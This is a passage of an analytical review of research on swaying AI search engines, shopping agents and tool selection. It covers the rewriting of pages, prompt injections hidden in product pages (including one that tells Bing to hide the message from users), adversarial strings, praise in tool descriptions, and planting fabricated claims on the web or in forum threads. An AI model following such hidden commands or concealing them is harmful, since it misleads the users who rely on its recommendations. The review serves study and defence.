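The gains described so far are for a publisher who rewrites alone. In C-SEO Bench, the average gain per adopter fell steadily as more of the ten competing products used the same method, and approached zero when all of them did. The near-zero result comes almost entirely from measuring gain as a change in rank. When ten products share ten places, one can rise only if another falls, so the average change is zero once all ten have rewritten, however well the method works.

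The same arithmetic explains why publishers may keep rewriting after the gain has nearly disappeared. Suppose nine of ten monitor makers adopt a rewriting method and each gains 0.05 places. The tenth then loses 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 places, and it would have to rewrite its page too to return to about where it started.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested rewriting all five sources at once. When references were added to every source, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They take this as a sign that rewriting can help small publishers compete with large ones. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because lower-ranked pages usually start with a smaller share of the answer. If the top page began with 30% and the fifth with 8%, each would change by about 9 percentage points. A fifth-ranked page can also belong to a large company. The effect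 also depends on the strategy. When all five sources were rewritten to be more fluent, the fifth page gained only 2%.

### When the search has to find the page again

*GEO*, *C-SEO Bench* and *E-GEO* all keep the competing documents fixed, which *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard way to compare methods. Keeping them fixed leaves out any effect the rewrite has on retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues considered an effect on retrieval less likely because their edits don't change a site's domain or links.

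In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption. They collected 171,003 web pages and built an engine with all three stages: retrieval, reranking and writing the answer. For each query, they picked a page that had reached the last stage, rewrote it without using the query, put it back in the index and ran all three stages again.

Rewriting the body text brought only marginal gains in the final answer and made pages harder to retrieve, so some dropped out of the results. This engine searches with BM25, which matches words, so a smoother or simpler text can lose the words that people search for.

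Titles, summaries for search engines, headings and machine-readable labels partly protected pages from this loss. The engine ranks each field separately, gives it a score of 1/(κ + rank), where κ is a constant, and adds up the scores. In an example with κ = 60 and only two fields, the title ranks 3rd and the body ranks 5th. If a rewrite pushes the body down to 50th, the body's score falls by 41% but the page's total falls by only 20%, because the title still ranks 3rd. Kim and colleagues got the best overall results by adapting the rewrite to each stage.

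The design probably makes rewriting look somewhat worse for retrieval than it is. Every test page was already in the context, so a rewrite could push a page out but couldn't bring one in, and almost any edit, even a harmless one, would push some pages out. A maker whose page isn't currently retrieved has no place to lose and might gain one by adding the words that buyers use. Engines that search by meaning as well as by words may also lower a reworded page's ranking less than BM25 does.

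### Current engines reading live pages

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and none of the main experiments had a commercial engine open rewritten pages on the web. Kong and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.6 Thinking, Grok and ChatGPT running GPT-6. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, the original and one from each of five rewriting methods, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. They then gave each engine the six addresses and asked for a ranking.

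CORE did far better than AgenticGEO, the statistics strategy and the methods from *C-SEO Bench* and *E-GEO*. It adds text to a product's description, observes how the engine ranks the product, and revises the text to improve the ranking. Its version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% by chance.

CORE had an advantage over the others because its final rounds used ChatGPT's own rankings for products it wasn't yet winning. That can't fully explain its success on Gemini and Grok, which gave it no feedback. But when Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's versions last on average and most often put the original first. A text tuned to one model can therefore do well on some other engines but rank below the original on another.

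CORE's success rate on ChatGPT also depended on how the products were presented. It was 74% with the addresses in one order and 94% in the reverse order, and it fell from 84% to 76% when neutral names replaced product names that included the name of the rewriting method. All five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the description. A maker can't legitimately rewrite reviews, so the results apply more to a seller who fakes reviews than to an honest one.

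Since the engines received the addresses, this experiment also leaves out the search step. It shows that text on live pages can sway current engines once they read it. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the same part of the process with GPT-3.5.

### How the results fit together

The disagreement between *GEO* and *C-SEO Bench* looks sharpest because they tested many of the same strategies. *C-SEO Bench* attributes it to the measures, arguing that *GEO*'s gains decline once the word count is adjusted for position. The published numbers don't support that explanation, since adding quotations raised the plain word share by 43% and the position-adjusted share by 41%.

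Different measures can still explain part of the conflict. In the three-sentence answer above, suppose the health site adds a useful quotation and the second sentence grows from 15 to 30 words. The site's position-adjusted share rises from 39.4% to 51.4%, a relative gain of 30%. The answer still cites the site second, so C-SEO Bench would record no gain.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on the original text. Liu and Xu applied the same methods to advertising pages written by GPT-4o-mini and to existing pages written by people. The table shows the change in visibility in percentage points, with results for GPT-4o-mini as the engine in the first column.

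| Method | AI-written pages | Human-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | −2.3 | +1.3 |
| Statistics added | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| More fluent | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Keyword stuffing | −1.6 | +0.7 |
| AutoGEO's general rules | −2.1 | +4.1 |

Liu and Xu's explanation is that rewriting fills gaps in a rough text but adds clutter to a polished one. The AI-written advertisements already contained statistics and quotations, so adding more could help little. If this is right, the average gain should keep shrinking as more of the web is written with AI, even if no engine changes. Even the human-written pages gained far less here than in the original experiment. Their share started at 18.7%, and adding quotations raised it by about 7% of that figure.

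The optimizers probably do so much better than fixed advice because they get feedback from the engine. AutoGEO, FeatGEO and CORE all test texts or rules against an engine and keep what works, whereas "sound authoritative" is the same advice for every page. The monitor maker could do this too, by repeatedly asking an engine the same questions and revising its page. The revised page would be specific to that engine, and possibly to that version of it.

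All of these explanations are compatible with the losses in SAGEO Arena, because the effects occur at different stages. In the earlier illustration, a rewrite raised the chance of citation by 40%, and a 29% fall in retrieval was enough to cancel that gain. A consultant could truthfully advertise the 40% gain to the maker without having measured the change in retrieval.

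## Steering recommendations and tool choices

A bigger share of the answer does little for the monitor maker if the answer recommends a rival. Preference manipulation attacks are meant to change which product, site or tool a model picks from several. Their published success rates are often above 80%, far beyond the gains from ordinary rewriting. Part of the difference comes from what the experimenters held fixed, and part comes from hidden commands, which don't depend on the model's preferences.

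### Fictitious cameras on Bing

Nestaas and colleagues put 50 dummy pages for fictitious cameras, books and news stories on their own domain and tested them on Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In one experiment, they asked Bing to look up several of the fictitious cameras along with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, and then make a recommendation. Bing could recommend more than one camera in an answer. Adding a hidden command to the fictitious cameras' pages raised the rate at which Bing recommended them from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the 57.9% rate for the real cameras from known brands.

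Another test compared two fictitious cameras, both of which Bing always recommended when neither camera's page contained an attack. Adding a command to one camera's page made Bing recommend that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The command could not raise that camera's recommendation rate above 100%, so the difference came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

The command can also work from an unrelated page among the search results. Nestaas and colleagues used such a page to promote one news site and suppress the others. This worked on Bing in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the command, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

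The main limitation is that the queries named the researchers' own domain, because the dummy pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. Real shoppers wouldn't name it. Nestaas and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their lab's GitHub page, which did rank well. They hid a command in a footnote and asked general questions about the lab. Three models on Perplexity followed the command in all 23 runs in which they read the page. But a page describing a university lab has far fewer competitors than a page recommending a camera.

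These attacks worked mainly by giving commands. The closest thing to a preference was that Bing followed an attack more readily when its wording matched the user's request. With a close match, the attacker's camera was the only product in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Nestaas and colleagues also report that addressing Bing by name and praising the product sometimes worked without an explicit instruction. Their printed example is less clear-cut, because it states which camera Bing should recommend and asks Bing to hide the message from the user.

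### Attacks with near-perfect scores

Other experiments on product rankings report similar success under conditions a seller would rarely have. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the open model Llama-2 a fixed list of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. They had white-box access, so they could use the model's internal weights to calculate how each change to the text would affect the output. Over 2,000 rounds, an algorithm adjusted a short string in one machine's listing to make the model more likely to name that machine first. A $199 machine that Llama-2 had almost never recommended became its usual top choice.

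The resulting string is gibberish to a human reader, so it reveals little about which styles models favour. It also became unreliable when Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, improving the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials. For a cheaper machine that usually ranked second, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Strings tuned on shuffled lists worked more reliably. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this calculation on ChatGPT, because it requires the model's weights.

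Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, needed no such access. They collected 1,147 real product pages and ran tests on groups of eight competing products. A second model wrote the attack text and revised it based on the results of earlier attempts, and the researchers placed the final text at the top of a low-ranked product's page. This reliably raised the product's ranking, and the attacks also worked on Perplexity. However, the attacks were prompt injections, and the tests assumed that the search had already retrieved the page. The researchers also prompted the model to include every product in its answer, so a product couldn't drop out.

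*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, the method that did best in Kong and colleagues' test on live pages. The researchers took lists of ten products from Amazon's search, always chose the last one as the target, and appended text to its listing. With the best type of text, the target reached first place in 80.3% of trials and the top five in 91.4%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

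Three features of the design flatter these figures:

- **The baseline.** The models mostly kept Amazon's order, so the last product started with a success rate of 0%. In a randomly ordered list, it would reach the top five half the time without any attack.
- **The feedback.** The model under test also wrote the text, with feedback from rankings of the same ten products. A seller can query ChatGPT too, but doesn't know which nine rivals will appear beside its product in a stranger's search.
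- **The reviews.** One type of text imitated a customer who had bought the product and compared it with others. No such customer existed. This type worked best on Gemini and Grok, while GPT-4o and Claude responded more to a step-by-step argument for ranking the product higher.

CORE is still better evidence about preferences than the other two attacks, because its arguments and reviews read as ordinary text. But some of its success could come from the false experiences it describes, which a model can't check, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of style.

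### What praise alone does for a tool

Tool descriptions allow a more controlled test, since an experimenter can offer a model two copies of the same tool and change one sentence. Nestaas and colleagues ran a less controlled experiment with plugins (add-on tools for a chatbot). They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 several plugins that claimed to fetch news or flight schedules, some of them tied to a particular provider. An attack made a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin as a comparable one, and in some cases raised the plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

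The paper attributes the result to exaggerated claims rather than instructions. But the attack description it prints for a news plugin contains both a false claim that rival providers committed serious crimes and a command to use only this plugin, so the 7.2 figure can't be attributed to the model's preferences alone.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested claims and commands separately. For each of 258 user requests that a single tool could handle, they added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They tested the two tools in both orders because GPT-4.1, when given two identical tools, correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows a model's correct uses of the edited copy divided by its correct uses of the original.

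| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Instruction to use it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Google named as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 users claimed | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The claim worked better than the command on both models. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11. *MPMA* (2025) describes the same weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. An MCP weather service got the model to choose it by claiming to be the best in the world, and a subtler version did so by advertising its reliability and precision.

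Newer models still respond to praise. Wang (*Advertising to Agents*, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool can do. The table shows how many percentage points each addition gained for a tool competing with an equivalent one, averaged over both orders of the two tools.

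| Addition | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Approval by unnamed experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of satisfied users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

An empty superlative had about as much effect as a real specification. The figures for mini cover only three kinds of tool, while those for nano cover eleven. On other kinds of tool that Wang had held back until the end, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 and 31 points, but none of the four had a statistically significant effect alone.

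Larger models also favored promoted tools in an earlier, exploratory experiment, although the sales copy in that experiment was also longer and hinted at extra capabilities. With five tools to choose from, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4 mini picked the heavily promoted one every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 47% of the time, more than twice the 20% expected by chance, though no single kind of praise had much effect on its choices.

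Mild praise failed in Nestaas and colleagues' plugin experiment but succeeded here, which may be because both the models and the choices differed. The news plugins offered different outlets, which gave the model another basis for choosing, whereas Faghih and colleagues and Wang offered near-identical tools. Praise may work mostly by breaking ties between similar tools, as list position does. For nano, moving a tool from second to first place gained 72 points when the descriptions were identical, 47 when they were merely equivalent, and nothing when one tool didn't cover the country or language in the request.

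Besides settling ties, praise can lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the task when the comparison is hard. It never led either model to a tool with the wrong coverage. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, adding all four kinds of praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Wang sorted the limits into these groups after seeing the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

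### Shopping agents

In the studies of tools, the model compares two listings and has little other information, whereas a shopping agent also sees prices, ratings and photographs. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products at a time and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. For each of eight kinds of goods, they picked one product, showed GPT-4.1 the page and every product's sales, and asked it to improve that product's description without inventing features. They then reran the same 200 trials with the new description.

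The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product. In the other six, the share rose by between 9 and 24 points, with the largest gain for a phone cover with Gemini. The averages are far below Wang's 43 points, which would be expected if wording matters less when other information is available. They are also probably the best guide to what an honest monitor maker could gain in a shop, because the text contained no commands or invented facts.

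Changing other information on the page can have larger effects. In randomized trials, Allouah and colleagues found that raising a product's average rating by a tenth of a star would increase its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge would raise the same 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label would lower it to 8% or 9%. A dishonest seller might therefore gain more from buying a few good ratings than from rewriting the description. The gains may not last, because a model's preferences can change when it is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top one.

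### When every seller attacks

If one seller can gain this way, its rivals have a reason to copy it. The result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had attacked. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) gives formulas for two sellers of interchangeable products. The table applies them to two monitor makers who share a market worth 1, where an attack costs 0.05 and succeeds 80% of the time. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split the market, but it loses half its value because the recommendations have become less useful.

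| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker refrains** | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.85 |
| **Maker attacks** | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

The maker's payoff comes first in each cell. Attacking raises that payoff from 0.50 to 0.85 if the rival refrains, and from 0.10 to 0.29 if the rival attacks. Both therefore attack, and each gets 0.29 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both refrained.

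Nestaas and colleagues observed this pattern in practice when they had Bing and Perplexity choose among four of the researchers' products and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. A product always did better with an attack than without one, but all the products lost recommendations as more pages contained attacks. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. With plugins, the outcome depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus chose a neutral news plugin by default and switched to a rival when only that rival attacked. When several attacked, it went back to the neutral plugin or chose none, so a plugin could do better by not attacking.

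Those experiments used commands or extreme claims, but Wang's results imply a milder dilemma for ordinary praise. With GPT-5.4 mini, the four kinds of praise together multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 10. If only one of two otherwise equal tools carries the praise, it gets 10/11 of the traffic, or about 91%. If both carry it, each gets 50%, as before, but both providers have paid for the text. Each provider still profits from adding praise unless it costs more than about 82% of the income from an equal share of the traffic, and four sentences cost almost nothing. Sellers therefore lose little, but users may lose more because the descriptions become a less reliable guide to the tools.

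Sellers who meet repeatedly have a reason to hold back, since an attack today can provoke attacks tomorrow. Hu studies the harshest version, in which a single attack ends restraint forever. In the example above, the first attack gains a maker 0.35 once and then costs it 0.21 in every later period. It is worth refraining if the maker values income in the next period at a fraction δ of income now, and δ is at least

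δ* = (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Here p is the attack's success rate, c is its cost, and β is the share of the market's value that survives when both attacks succeed. With the numbers above, the threshold is δ* = 0.70/1.12 = 0.625. If the rival retaliates once and then stops, the threshold rises to 1 − 2c/p, or 0.875, because a milder punishment deters less.

The formula also shows how a partial defence can backfire. If the search company cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 50% and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.64, so makers with a δ of 0.62 would start to attack. A less reliable attack gains less, but the war that follows also does less damage, and here the second effect is slightly larger. A much stronger defence does work in this example, because an attack that costs 0.05 is unprofitable once it succeeds less than 10% of the time. But if weaker attacks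 cost almost nothing, some remain worth trying at any success rate above zero.

Hu takes some of the inputs from experiments. Pfrommer and colleagues' bills for model use ranged from $15 to $450, so in a market that yields $10,000 per period, the cost is at most 0.045 of the yield. The loss of value when everyone attacks has much weaker support. Hu cites Nestaas and colleagues for it, but they measured recommendations, not sales or users' trust.

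Hu's hopeful result, that sellers may refrain from attacking each other, requires two identical sellers who expect to compete forever and can see after each period whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, which would make restraint harder to sustain. A monitor maker that slips down ChatGPT's list can't easily tell a rival's attack from a model update or a better product. Even under ideal conditions, restraint is only one possible outcome, since a maker who expects the rival to attack in every period does best to attack too. When sellers differ, Hu finds that restraint depends on the seller most tempted to attack. That may be the one with the cheapest attack or the one with the least interest in future income, such as a seller who plans to abandon its brand name after one season.

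## Planting claims on the open web: field tests and cases

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker's text was already in the model's input. On the open web, a seller must first get an assistant to find the text. The assistant may then retrieve the page without citing it, or cite it without repeating its claims. If it does repeat a claim, the user may not believe it or act on it. The field tests measure citation and repetition, so evidence about users has to come from real cases, and there is very little of it.

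### An invented protocol on ordinary websites

Liu and colleagues first looked into where to publish. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including four that mainly serve English speakers: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. On average, about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary people. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. Reddit was harder, because new accounts must first build up a reputation score and moderators delete many posts.

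The main test used a made-up engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The articles about it said it cut bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7% and named a research institute that doesn't exist. Before publication, none of the ten services could give any specific facts about the method. In April the researchers published one article about it on each of nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. They did the same for an invented split keyboard and for an opinion, backed by an invented statistic, about whether AI will replace junior programmers. They then asked every service five questions per topic each day for a week.

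Eight services cited the posts about the protocol, including all four English-language services. The table shows how those four and Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, answered starting on the day each first cited a post.

| Service | Answers counted | Cited a planted post | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
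| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |

These rates leave out the days before a service found the posts. ChatGPT's 35% is 7 out of 20 answers, and those 7 make up roughly a fifth of its answers over the whole week. Perplexity cited the posts in 13 answers without repeating any of their distinctive details, so a citation alone doesn't show that a planted claim reached the reader.

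The services cited posts on the other two topics much less often. Among the English-language services, only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 4 of 35 answers, and none cited the posts about the keyboard. Of the 176 answers that cited any planted post, 129 were about the protocol.

A second round of tests suggests that posts about invented products can influence assistants' answers. Liu and colleagues made up ten more things, including a toy, a theme park and a soy-milk shop, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in the answers of at least three services within a week. The tenth, an aroma storage box, failed on every service, apparently because the services misread its name or rewrote it into something else. Across all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted post and 29% repeated a planted detail, though DeepSeek cited nothing in either round.

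The keyboard may have done worse because the later questions about it involved comparisons and a decision to buy, which gave real keyboards a chance to compete. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, since the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

A planted claim takes longer to remove than to plant. The researchers deleted all the articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later.

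### Where the text appears

In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles with conflicting claims about little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that AI services often cite and the other on a site that the services rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first in all five pairs. The best of the other sites needed 20 articles before any service cited one, and a self-hosted WordPress site with 40 articles was still not cited within a week.

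Publishing more articles on a good site helps, but with diminishing returns. An invented product with twenty articles on Sohu received 128 citations, compared with 24 for one with a single article. The comparison is loose because each number of articles was tested with a different product. ChatGPT cited none of the articles.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* reports a similar experiment on sites the researchers ran. They published one page on each of 56 topics with little or no coverage and waited 25 days. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. In 31% of the 504 answers, the assistant used the page's content or at least listed the page as a source. The rate depended heavily on the host.

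| Host of the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, with existing links | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google for indexing | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The old domain made a large difference with Gemini but none with ChatGPT. The row of zeros is probably there because the search index didn't contain the pages, so the search couldn't return them. The WordPress site may also have been missing from the index.

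How a page was written had no detectable effect on its success. Most of the 56 pages had five features that are supposed to attract citations, including statistics, source references and an early summary, while ten pages had none. The analysis rules out a doubling of the odds of success from these features, but with only ten plain pages it could have missed a smaller benefit. The lack of a detectable effect makes sense when a page has no competing pages.

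Skeptical questions didn't reliably keep the planted page out of answers, but they led to more warnings. Answers that used the page's content included a warning in 41% of cases after a skeptical question and 16% after a neutral one.

### Thirteen words in a forum thread

An attacker can also add a comment to a page that assistants already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. The Cornell Tech researchers considered it unethical to pollute the live web, so they posted nothing online and instead used software to intercept the agent's search results and add the planted text whenever a chosen page came up.

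The researchers used three open-source agents running GPT-4o-mini and 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel Comcast or where to find Mexican food near Austin. The agents kept returning to the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. For each group and agent, the researchers picked the most frequently retrieved page with user-generated content, usually on Reddit. They then edited that page's snippet in the search results, adding about 13 words that recommended something invented, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca.

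| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the invented item, if the page came up | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column. Across all runs, the attack put the invented item into 22% to 37% of reports. The agents never named the item when the altered page didn't come up, so the planted words were clearly responsible.

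The simulation makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, though. A snippet has only about 25 words, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page. A real comment would have to survive moderation and get indexed, and the search engine would have to choose those 13 words for the snippet. A second version of the test didn't depend on the snippet. The researchers put about 130 words at the end of complete Reddit threads, using up to three threads per group, and the invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

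The results also varied by topic. When the altered page came up, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the attack failed at the search stage, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results. It did better on 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements with little scientific evidence, where one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

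None of this shows how commercial agents would behave. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's version, so a forum comment would have little chance of being cited there. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums changed their rules and reported that people were already trying such attacks. Nobody has measured whether any of those attempts worked.

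### The hot-dog champion

In the best-known test on the live web, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a joke article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website. It described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating its claims, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not present them as fact, according to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*.

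Germain had also made up a list of traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the recording, an AI Overview described two of them as real. So someone other than Germain got the planted claims just by searching, though for something nobody would normally look up. The hot dog test has the same limitation, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show no search interest in the topic.

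His site gets little traffic, but it worked within a day, while Liu and colleagues' WordPress site still hadn't worked after a week. Search engines may already have been visiting his site regularly, and his title closely matched the question.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that ranked her first in a later contest, in Paris, but the assistant she tested still named him. He suspects that his head start was the reason, because by then several blogs had repeated his claim, as had his own BBC story, which said it was false. If he is right, exposing the hoax helped the claim persist, although a single failed attempt could also be due to chance.

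Germain asked the companies for comment. By his account, Google and OpenAI said they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Why empty topics are easy to capture

An invented name makes the model more likely to search, and hardly any other pages compete with the planted one, so it doesn't need to rank well. When the model writes the answer, it has no prior knowledge that could contradict the page. The same lack of knowledge made GPT-3.5 easier to mislead in Chen, Jin and colleagues' tests.

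A well-covered subject can contain the same kind of gap. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, the most successful pages attached a false claim to a recent event, and their odds of success were about 3.6 times the average. One of them claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Many pages covered the airshow, but no others discussed that claim. The odds of success were lowest for questions that assumed a conspiracy, at about 0.3 times the average, perhaps because their wording makes models more cautious.

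The market for blood-pressure monitors is crowded, but a maker could invent a topic within it that no one else has written about. It might coin the term "triple-pulse calibration", publish the only explanation of it, and print "Ask your AI assistant about triple-pulse calibration" on the box. A buyer who did so would probably get the maker's own advertising as an answer. Getting buyers to use the term is the hard part, and the experiments did not test this because the researchers typed the questions themselves.

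Competing sources can push a planted page out of the search results or contradict it when the model reads both. This is the most likely reason the posts about junior programmers did so badly, since people had already written a lot on the subject. But a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several models about false claims circulating online. Some models repeated the claims before and after Full Fact published articles correcting them. For a correction to work, it has to be in the model's context, and the model has to give it more weight than the pages it corrects.

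Attackers can also supply the additional sources themselves. In *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, Mirchandani (2026) attributes a fabricated story in the DuckDuckGo assistant's answers to coordinated misinformation. Coordination might work because, as Schuster and colleagues found, models follow repeated claims.

### Russian propaganda and the gaps in news coverage

The same question is central to a dispute about Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Assistants sometimes cite such sites. One view is that the network publishes in bulk to feed its claims to AI models, and that the citations show this works. According to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Alyukov and colleagues argue instead that Kremlin-linked sites appear in models' answers because of data voids, not flooding.

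If the volume of articles explains the citations, assistants should cite the network even on questions that reliable outlets cover well, and more articles should bring more citations on those questions. If gaps in coverage explain them, the citations should cluster on questions that nobody else has addressed, and a single page could be enough. The field tests fit the second explanation better, since one page often shaped the answers on a topic nobody else had covered, while 40 articles on an obscure site had no effect. But none of the tests came close to the scale of a state-backed network.

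Vykopal and colleagues found disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. Few subjects get more coverage than the war, but the finding may not be evidence for flooding, because a fabricated incident within the war may be covered only by the people who invented it.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions, one about what the network's operators intend and the other about why they succeed. The operators may well intend to influence AI models and still succeed only where there are gaps. The reason they succeed matters more to someone running an assistant, because blocking the network's domains would leave the gaps for another publisher to fill. Either way, the evidence is about citations and repeated claims, and doesn't show that readers changed their minds.

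### Ranking yourself first, or paying someone to do it

Germain got the idea for his test from Lily Ray, a search consultant, who told him that companies do the same thing to promote their products. A company publishes a list of the ten best products of some kind and puts its own at the top. Germain cites a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT drew on such a list about 44% of the time when asked for the best of something.

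That figure is worth following up, but it is weak evidence of the list's effect on recommendations, because ChatGPT may cite a list by the monitor maker and still recommend one of the nine rivals on it. Measuring the effect would require comparing recommendations with and without the list in the search results. Germain also reports more worrying examples, including information about a medical product drawn from a fake study that a company had put online.

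Companies can pay others to do this work. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that advertise services to raise a client's visibility in AI answers, at entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some claim hundreds of clients. These are the sellers' own statements, and none shows that the service works.

The researchers invented a medical-sounding imaging method called PedoSAT and paid a Chinese provider $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes, the provider had delivered 13 public posts on five platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of the posts, on Sohu, and repeated details that no service had mentioned before the purchase.

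The timing and the invented details leave little doubt that the purchase caused the citation. But this was one provider, one topic and one assistant, and PedoSAT had no competitors. China's consumer-rights television programme exposed a similar case in March 2026, involving a smart wristband that was also fictional. Neither case shows what $14 would buy a maker of real monitors, who would have to compete with every other monitor.

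Liu and colleagues sent their findings to the companies behind all ten services. The companies behind six, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and indicated that they would take it into account in future product work.

### A fraud victim who checks

The closest thing to evidence about users' decisions comes from a criminal case. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as an injured San Francisco 49ers football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports that he had described himself as a player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, his posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" confirm that he was a real 49ers player. He also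 appears to have shared screenshots of an AI Overview that said so.

The allegations don't establish that any of the women paid because of an AI answer, and the documents don't separate AI from ordinary search. The man may not have set out to manipulate an assistant, since the posts could have convinced the women directly. But women who looked him up to check his story against an independent source sometimes got a summary of his own posts.

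## Testing whether an assistant can be swayed

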